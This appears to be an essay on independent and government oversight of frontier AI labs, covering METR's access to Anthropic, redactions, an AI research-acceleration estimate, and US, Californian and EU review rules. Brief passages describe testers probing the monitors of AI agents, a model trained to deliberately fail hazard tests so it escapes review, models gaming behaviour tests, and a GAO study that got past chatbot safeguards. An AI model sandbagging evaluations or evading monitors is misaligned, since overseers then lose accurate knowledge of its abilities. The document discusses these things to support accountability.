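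The redaction statement was also loose. METR stated that, except where its report said otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing, but it decided for itself what counted as important. It acknowledged that companies had removed, without any note to readers, "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims. METR also left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a customer or a regulator would probably want to know which of the four had the weakest safeguards.

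METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but only as a courtesy, and made minor edits in response. Some earlier contracts had required METR to get a company's approval before publishing.

### How the terms changed

METR takes no payment from AI companies. These engagements differ in what METR could see and what the company could stop it from publishing.

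| Engagement | What METR could see | The company's control over publication | A limit on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot risk report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, test data, interviews | Anthropic redacted its own report and asked METR to comment on the redactions | Answers to the checklist stayed private |
| Claude Opus 4.6 risk report, March 2026 | Unredacted report and other material | Redactions and a veto | The model was already on sale |
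| Four-company pilot, May 2026 | Best internal models and unpublished information | No veto over the report, but each company could redact its own information or leave silently | No comparison between companies |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, 20 October 2026 | Examples missing from the public version | A veto | Readers could not see those examples |
| Pace of Anthropic's research, 5 November 2026 | Internal measurements, scores of unreleased models, about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything not already public | Most of the best evidence removed |
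| Team based at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto, and redactions only in narrow categories | Customer data, legal advice and model architecture off limits |

The terms did not improve steadily. METR published a report on four companies that none of them could block, but five months later Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of 20 October. Anthropic let METR publish it, although it was critical. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic also kept examples out of the public version that had lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring. Without describing those examples, METR was able to tell readers that the public version alone would give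 them too favorable a view of Anthropic.

METR's staff have also tested companies' safeguards directly. METR's *Updates* page lists two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic in March and one at OpenAI in October, in which testers looked for ways around the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. An employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, joined the OpenAI exercise. Both teams found new weaknesses. Readers do not have to trust the testers' judgment so much in this kind of work, because the company can check whether each reported weakness is real, though this does not reveal any weaknesses the testers missed. METR and Redwood had also investigated at OpenAI for six days in August, a very short time for outsiders to learn how a large company works.

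### Twice as fast

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and it reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The danger is that models that help build their successors could make new abilities appear faster than anyone can prepare for them.

METR's list of what it saw, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, measurements of how efficiently Anthropic trains them, the computing power used, staff surveys and internal documents. The two Anthropic researchers who probably knew most about the subject met METR often and did analysis for it. Anthropic refused a few requests because the information was too sensitive. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did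 not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to.

Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true pace was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Part of the evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it had risen at 1.9 times their previous rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks could put the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make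 the later rise look steeper than it was.

The index therefore cannot establish the headline figure alone, and METR also relied on its interviews and on evidence it could not publish. It estimated that AI was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration by October, but called this a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave this little weight, because a researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon still has to wait for the computers to run them, and all ten may fail.

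Outsiders could hardly have detected the acceleration from public information. Mowshowitz points out that the released models' scores alone are compatible with an unchanged rate of progress apart from a single jump when Anthropic built Claude Mythos. The unreleased models' scores make that explanation much less likely.

METR also found a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which it could do only because it had read both. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public statement was defensible, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it sounded much more certain than the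 private one. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The difference mattered because Anthropic has promised to respond when its models reach certain thresholds. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

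### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that was not already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR's findings did depend on it. METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

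METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Accounts by Mowshowitz and Brinsa, along with NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, show how the omissions affected METR's main questions.

| Question | What METR could tell the public | What it had to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | About twice the earlier rate | More detailed estimates |
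| How much of the acceleration comes from AI? | Probably most of it | Some of the evidence used to weigh AI against other causes |
| Will anything slow it down within a year? | METR saw no significant bottleneck | The analysis of several possible bottlenecks |
| What did METR examine? | A summary list | The detailed description |

The loss in the third row is probably the most serious. Forecasts of a runaway acceleration depend on whether bottlenecks such as a shortage of data or computing power will get in the way, and outside experts have studied both. METR said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail, and that it was not confident in its current view. Outside experts might have spotted a mistake in the analysis, but they have not seen it.

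Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR said that its table or notes in the text covered all the important ones, though a few of those descriptions had to be vague.

METR complained that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its staff disagreed among themselves, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how the evidence fitted together. Because the public could not weigh the evidence for itself, METR said that the report lacked evidence transparency and that people would have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

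### The defence that disclosure would help rivals

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post on the day of publication (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that revealing exactly what drove the acceleration could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that the company was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks of the redactions.

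This is a good argument for hiding methods. A rival that learned which change in training had helped most could skip many experiments that would fail. A company that had just asked the whole industry to slow down could hardly publish that information. And Anthropic did let METR publish that nothing obvious stands in the way of further acceleration, the finding that may do most to encourage a race.

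The argument does less to justify removing most of the best evidence. It is hard to see, for instance, how a rival could use a breakdown of Anthropic's disagreements about how much of the acceleration came from AI. The two reasons McCandlish gave also tend to apply to the same passages, because anything that would help a rival go faster is worth money to Anthropic, so readers cannot tell how much the company would have hidden if safety had been its only reason. METR had assessed the reasons for Anthropic's redactions in October 2025, but this time, according to Brinsa, it recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it.

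Anthropic could let others check the work without giving rivals a roadmap. A second team of evaluators could read the same evidence under the same promise of confidentiality and write its own conclusions before seeing METR's. If the evidence has several plausible interpretations, the public would learn a lot from whether the two teams chose the same one. Anthropic could also promise to publish the missing passages after a year. Its chief executive says the leading American companies are usually within months of one another, so rivals would probably have discovered most of the methods by then.

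### The dispute over editorial control

A few days before Anthropic announced METR's new access, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had each sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with such dealings told Reuters that to assess the risk, a reviewer may need the same facts that a company considers its most valuable intellectual property. Another source said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

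On 14 October METR published its own terms. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and to disclose any redactions or limits on access. Private interviews matter because employees may be less frank about their employer's safety work when a manager is listening.

Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day. It is creating three tiers of access for evaluators.

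- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
- In the second tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluator can dispute them publicly.
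- Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and nearly the access of an employee. METR is the only one so far.

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". In September, the company had promised stronger outside assessment in its chief executive's essay and in a voluntary White House agreement.

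Six METR researchers see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. CNA says these are off limits to METR, while UA.News says Anthropic can have them removed from METR's publications. Both may be true, since people working in an office are likely to come across things they were not meant to see.

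The assessment of 5 November was a separate project that began earlier, when Anthropic had a broader right to redact anything not already public. How much of what it removed would fit the new categories is unclear. Staff surveys and forecasts of bottlenecks are plainly not model architecture, but a company could stretch that term to cover many facts about how it trains a model. In October, Anthropic gave "compute or training information" as an example of what it could not make public. The embedded team's first report will therefore be a better test of the new terms than the announcement. If Anthropic again removes most of the best evidence, METR can at least dispute the redactions in public.

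Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access but is misleading about its power, because a bank examiner works for the state and the bank cannot choose or remove the examiner. Anthropic chose METR, and nothing in the announcement suggests that it would have to let METR stay.

UA.News reports that OpenAI has promised a similar approach. The details matter because of OpenAI's earlier demands over publication. An embedded evaluator who needs permission to publish could greatly improve the company's safety work without telling the public anything.

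### Confidential audits or public evidence

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues make the general case for confidential review. They argue that publication alone cannot show whether a company's claims are true, because many facts about its safety and security are legitimately secret and laypeople could not interpret some of them. They say auditors with deep access should check the claims and compare the company's practices with relevant standards.

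The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how far they can trust an audit. They range from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The levels help because "an independent expert has reviewed it" could mean that the expert spent a week with a summary or a year with the raw data. METR's autumn assessment had unusually broad access, but it relied mostly on data and analysis that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic could refuse requests. METR had no reason to suspect deception, but an investigation of that kind would not reliably catch a company that deliberately hid something.

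Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, accepts that such verification is valuable but thinks proposals for it are premature. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing personally. Cotra argues that an auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be true or false, and that AI companies seldom make precise claims about whether they could lose control of their models. Nobody has a settled method for measuring that risk. Companies report how their models do on tests of good behaviour, but a model may have learned in training to do well on the tests without behaving any better elsewhere.

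An accountant auditing a shop can count the stock and apply long-established rules, but an evaluator judging whether an AI model might turn against its developer has to decide what would count as evidence. If evaluators make such judgments in private, other researchers cannot challenge them, and standards that later auditors could apply will be harder to develop. Cotra therefore sees publishing the evidence as a way to create those standards as well as to keep companies honest.

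The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different kinds of claims. A confidential auditor could settle a claim like "We stopped this training run on 3 August" by looking at the company's computers, and the public would lose little by not seeing the logs. "The risk from this model is low" is a judgment on which informed people disagree. METR's November assessment was mostly a judgment of this second kind, which Cotra's position suits better. The people who had seen the evidence could not agree on what it meant, so a verdict without the evidence left out much of what readers needed.

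Publishing evidence carries risks that Cotra's argument does not remove. Some of the evidence would help attackers or speed up a race. Sharing secrets even with evaluators also gives thieves another place to steal them from. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but every evaluator with a company's secrets will be a target. This risk is a reason to demand good security from evaluators, and perhaps to have few of them, but it is no guide to which of their findings a company should suppress.

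### Is METR disinterested?

METR tries to avoid financial ties to the AI companies it evaluates. It is funded mainly by donations, refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The companies it evaluates do give it a lot of free use of their AI models. If one of them stopped, METR could presumably use its donations to pay for access to that company's public models.

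Whatever its funding, METR can examine an unreleased model only if the company grants access. As METR acknowledged, its need for good relations with companies influenced which redactions it contested in the four-company pilot and was one reason for the silent exit. By the strict definition METR is not disinterested, because it can lose access if a company dislikes its verdict. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company they assess. A team that works in Anthropic's offices and on its laptops at best barely meets the operational requirement.

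A reader of METR's summary of the pilot commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That was probably true in early 2026, but it was less true by October, when companies had publicly promised outside evaluation and few organisations could provide it. As Deeks argued about governments, outsiders have power over a secretive body as long as it cannot do without them. If Anthropic dismissed METR now, it would have to explain why and would struggle to find a replacement of the same standing. This may partly explain the new terms.

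METR's published record also counts in its favour. It said in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and in October that the company's evidence was not enough to confidently rule out misalignment. Its November finding went against its expectations, so METR was probably not just confirming what it already believed. Mowshowitz reports that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

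The published record cannot include reports that companies vetoed or pilots that they silently left, so METR's critics and admirers are judging it on an incomplete sample. METR could help by publishing how many assessments it has started, how many it has finished and how many a company has stopped, without naming the companies. The November finding was also not especially hard for Anthropic to accept. The company was about to go public, and a report that its models were improving twice as fast as before might have frightened regulators but would not necessarily have worried investors. A finding that led Anthropic to cancel a product launch would be a better test of both METR and Anthropic.

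CNA reports that experts have also questioned the evaluators' independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own. A company could get an easier review by picking a gentler evaluator, without interfering with its work, and stricter rules on redaction would not prevent this. Someone else, such as a regulator, could choose the evaluators, or someone with legal powers could demand the evidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for METR's full report. Members of Congress are not experts on training AI models, and some of them leak, but they could ask METR to explain the pages that Anthropic removed.

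## Government review of AI models under published and unpublished rules

METR can study Anthropic's unreleased models only because Anthropic lets it. Governments have much more leverage when they ask for access. In August 2026 the American government completed a framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but refused to publish it. California and the European Union have published their rules, although much of what developers report under them stays confidential.

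### The framework that officials kept private

The executive order that created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse on 2 June also gave officials 60 days to design the framework. The order is published in the Federal Register, but it directs the director of the NSA to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and help to choose those partners. The order does not authorise a compulsory licence.

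On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web, but the White House would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The next day officials briefed invited companies and told them the framework would stay private. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers, so the few small companies at the briefing were probably exceptions.

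The White House gave no reason for keeping its AI framework unpublished. It declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) and did not respond to Semafor, which reported that officials were planning a public event to promote the framework.

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework applies to closed models (whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit nearly final models, which makes sense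 if the aim is to test what customers will get. But a company's staff may already have used such a model for months, as Anthropic's did with Mythos.

A company that has read the framework therefore still cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered. It has to ask.

It may also doubt that the process is voluntary. Forlini recalls that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before letting them return. After that, a developer might hesitate to decline a review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, goes further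 and claims that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The order gives officials no such power, but outsiders cannot tell how closely officials follow it.

The public cannot learn much from the results of these reviews. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's findings, or even say that it took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". His comment could mean that officials found a serious flaw and OpenAI fixed it, or that they found nothing.

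Secrecy may also distort competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy entrenches the largest developers while keeping everyone else uninformed. Many of the companies that officials did not brief may have nothing to comply with, since the framework reportedly excludes open models and is likely to leave out less advanced ones. But these companies have to rely on press reports, and a small company that expects to build a much better model next year would want to plan for the review now.

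The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico story summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. A senior American official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, but the institute tested OpenAI's Astra before release. A short delay would do little harm if the institute then got full access, but without that access the public would lose a second review by a government that had no part in the first.

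### A lawsuit over seven pages

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records' value was "measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the process and Congress would soon decide whether to renew legal protections that the government said Gold Eagle needed.

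Twenty-eight groups from the left and right asked President Trump on 9 September to publish the framework, which was a request for second-order publicity. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but asked it to release the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

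The first records arrived within days. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes them as 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. They showed little more than that the White House's science adviser and its chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for joining Gold Eagle, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

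The government answered on 30 October that it would release nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that this was despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. In such lawsuits the government must supply a list, called a Vaughn index, that describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list.

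| Withheld records | Length | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation and legal advice |
| Draft executive order of 24 May, which covers the legal authority | 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages naming trusted partners | 46 pages | National security, the cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

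The case for withholding the partners' names is fairly strong. The government took the names from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence, and a hacker seeking an unreleased model could use them to identify businesses that already had it.

The case for keeping all seven pages of the framework secret is much weaker. Officials maintained that no part of it could be released separately, yet they had gone through it with a roomful of companies and planned an event to celebrate it. The definition of a covered model and the rule about access logs have been in the press since August without obvious harm. There is even less reason to keep the legal authority secret, because an attacker gains nothing from learning which statute the government relies on. American courts also generally refuse to treat a policy as internal deliberation once an agency has adopted it. However, the government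 also invokes the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final decisions.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds by early November, and the government does not appear to have released the framework since. The lawsuit at least made the government give reasons, nearly three months after Protect Democracy first asked.

### Should the tests be secret?

The government has a better argument for keeping its tests classified. If it published the tasks it uses to measure hacking ability, attackers would get a list of techniques the NSA worries about. Publishing the threshold might also reveal which defences the agency thinks are weak.

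Developers could exploit published tests too. Suppose a model can carry out 60 of the 100 attacks in a test, and the government reviews any model that can carry out at least 50. A developer that knew the test could train the model to fail 15 of the attacks it can carry out. The model would score 45 and escape review but be nearly as dangerous as before, because it could still carry out similar attacks that were not in the test. A developer might also spoil a published test by accident if the answers got into its training data.

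These arguments apply much more to the tasks than to the standard. Schools make a similar distinction when they publish the syllabus but keep the exam questions secret. A developer that knows only what kind of ability triggers a review can avoid it by building a less capable model, which the government should not mind. It could also train the model to hide its abilities in general, but competent evaluators should be checking for that anyway. OpenAI has published its own definition of "critical" hacking ability, and it is hard to see how that helped anyone attack a computer.

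The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, has shown that a government body can report on dangerous tests without revealing the method. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* describes an investigation that GAO published on 18 November. Investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, each in less than 12 hours, and obtained information for planning either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. GAO withheld the prompts and methods, and its detailed findings did not identify which platform had done what. It published the companies' replies and agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare the platforms. Readers could therefore judge how much weight to give the result, even though they could not repeat the tests.

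The government's specialist AI testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, has become less open. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it has stopped publishing its research, lacks a permanent leader, and was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Better funding would improve the tests, but people outside the government would need to see some results to confirm the improvement.

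### The one-page accord

On 29 September the White House published a different set of rules, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

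The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the accord. Each company promises controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive their reports.

These promises are public, but it would be difficult to prove that a company had broken one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The accord also leaves "independent" undefined, so a company could choose a firm that depends on it for most of its income. "Auditor or evaluator" covers two different jobs, since an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own procedures without testing a model. The reports go to the board, and nobody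 has to publish even a summary. Anthropic's tiers for outside evaluators, announced two weeks later, are far more specific.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance, as Gestión's *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa* notes.

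On 3 December, it did get the companies to agree to dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account.

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting its controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

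The auditors may therefore start work up to a month before any standards are agreed. That need not be a problem if the auditors help write demanding standards, but the companies could also choose auditors first and then adopt standards they already meet. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has announced a process by the first deadline, but they won't learn whether the process works unless someone publishes the auditor's findings.

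### What California requires in public

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The computing threshold is easy to state but could miss a dangerous model trained with fewer operations.

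A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, what it does about them, how it secures unreleased models and how it uses outside assessors. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The developer must follow its own framework and publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside assessors took part, though it does not have to use any.

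The developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the redacted text for five years. Readers have to trust the developer's explanation, and such explanations can be wrong, as METR found at Anthropic. But the attorney general could later compare the explanation with the redacted text, which gives the developer a reason to be careful. Like METR's redaction statements, the rule does not cover information the developer leaves out from the start.

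The public learns much less about internal use. The developer has to explain in its framework how it manages the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Those summaries are exempt from California's public records law. A developer does not have to publish a report on a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which staff use but customers never get.

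Whistleblowers can partly make up for this. A developer may not punish or gag an employee responsible for managing safety risks who reports a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation. The protection does not cover disclosures to the press, so the employees who spoke to Axios in November about dangerous unreleased models could not have relied on it.

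The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, a trivial sum for such a company, but a published framework also lets outsiders accuse the company of violating it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required, Fortune reported. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work alone for long periods. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The public could read the disputed passage and form a view, which it cannot do with the White House framework.

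California enacted laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating auditors, and Illinois now requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

### Europe's full report and public summary

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives regulators much more information than it gives the public. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act is binding, so a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

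For each of the most powerful models, a signatory sends the European Commission's AI Office a report that describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, redacted only where national security law requires it. The developer publishes a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. It may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information, and unlike in California, it does not have to explain each omission to readers.

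The Code is stronger on outside evaluators. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a genuine search finds nobody suitable. A signatory that uses no outside evaluators must tell the AI Office why. One that does must include their reports in its own and let the evaluators control what they publish. METR got comparable terms from Anthropic only in October 2026. However, the developer still picks the evaluators, and the exception for similar models could cover many models if the AI Office does not question how developers use it.

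The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, these fines could be far larger than California's.

| | Can outsiders know the rule? | Must someone explain what is withheld? | Can anyone outside both government and company check? |
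|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Only from leaks and the order behind it | Yes, but only once somebody sued | Nobody is known to have done so |
| White House accord | Yes, but it is vague | No | Yes, an auditor the company chooses, who reports to its board |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, including each large developer's own framework | Yes, for redactions in published documents | Not necessarily, though the developer must disclose outsiders' role |
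| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Not to the public | Usually, evaluators the developer chooses |

None of the four lets a citizen see the evidence. But under the California and European rules, a citizen can find out what a developer was supposed to do, and so can ask a regulator a precise question.

### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported in December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. A new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models and require limits on how fast models' abilities grow. Developers would be liable if their models' unintended actions harmed third parties. The act would leave stronger state laws in force.

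Like bank examiners, and unlike METR's team at Anthropic, the evaluators could stay without the company's permission. They could also verify that a company had paused training as promised. But they would work for the government, so they could not provide independent oversight of it. The Commerce Department houses the testing centre that stopped publishing its research. If Congress wants the public to benefit from the evaluators' access, it could require them to publish their conclusions and justify each omission, much as California requires developers to do.

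The act is still a discussion draft with a single Republican backer. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but President Trump, who prefers to let the companies police themselves, would have to sign it. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if it became law in January, the evaluators might not arrive until the middle of 2028.
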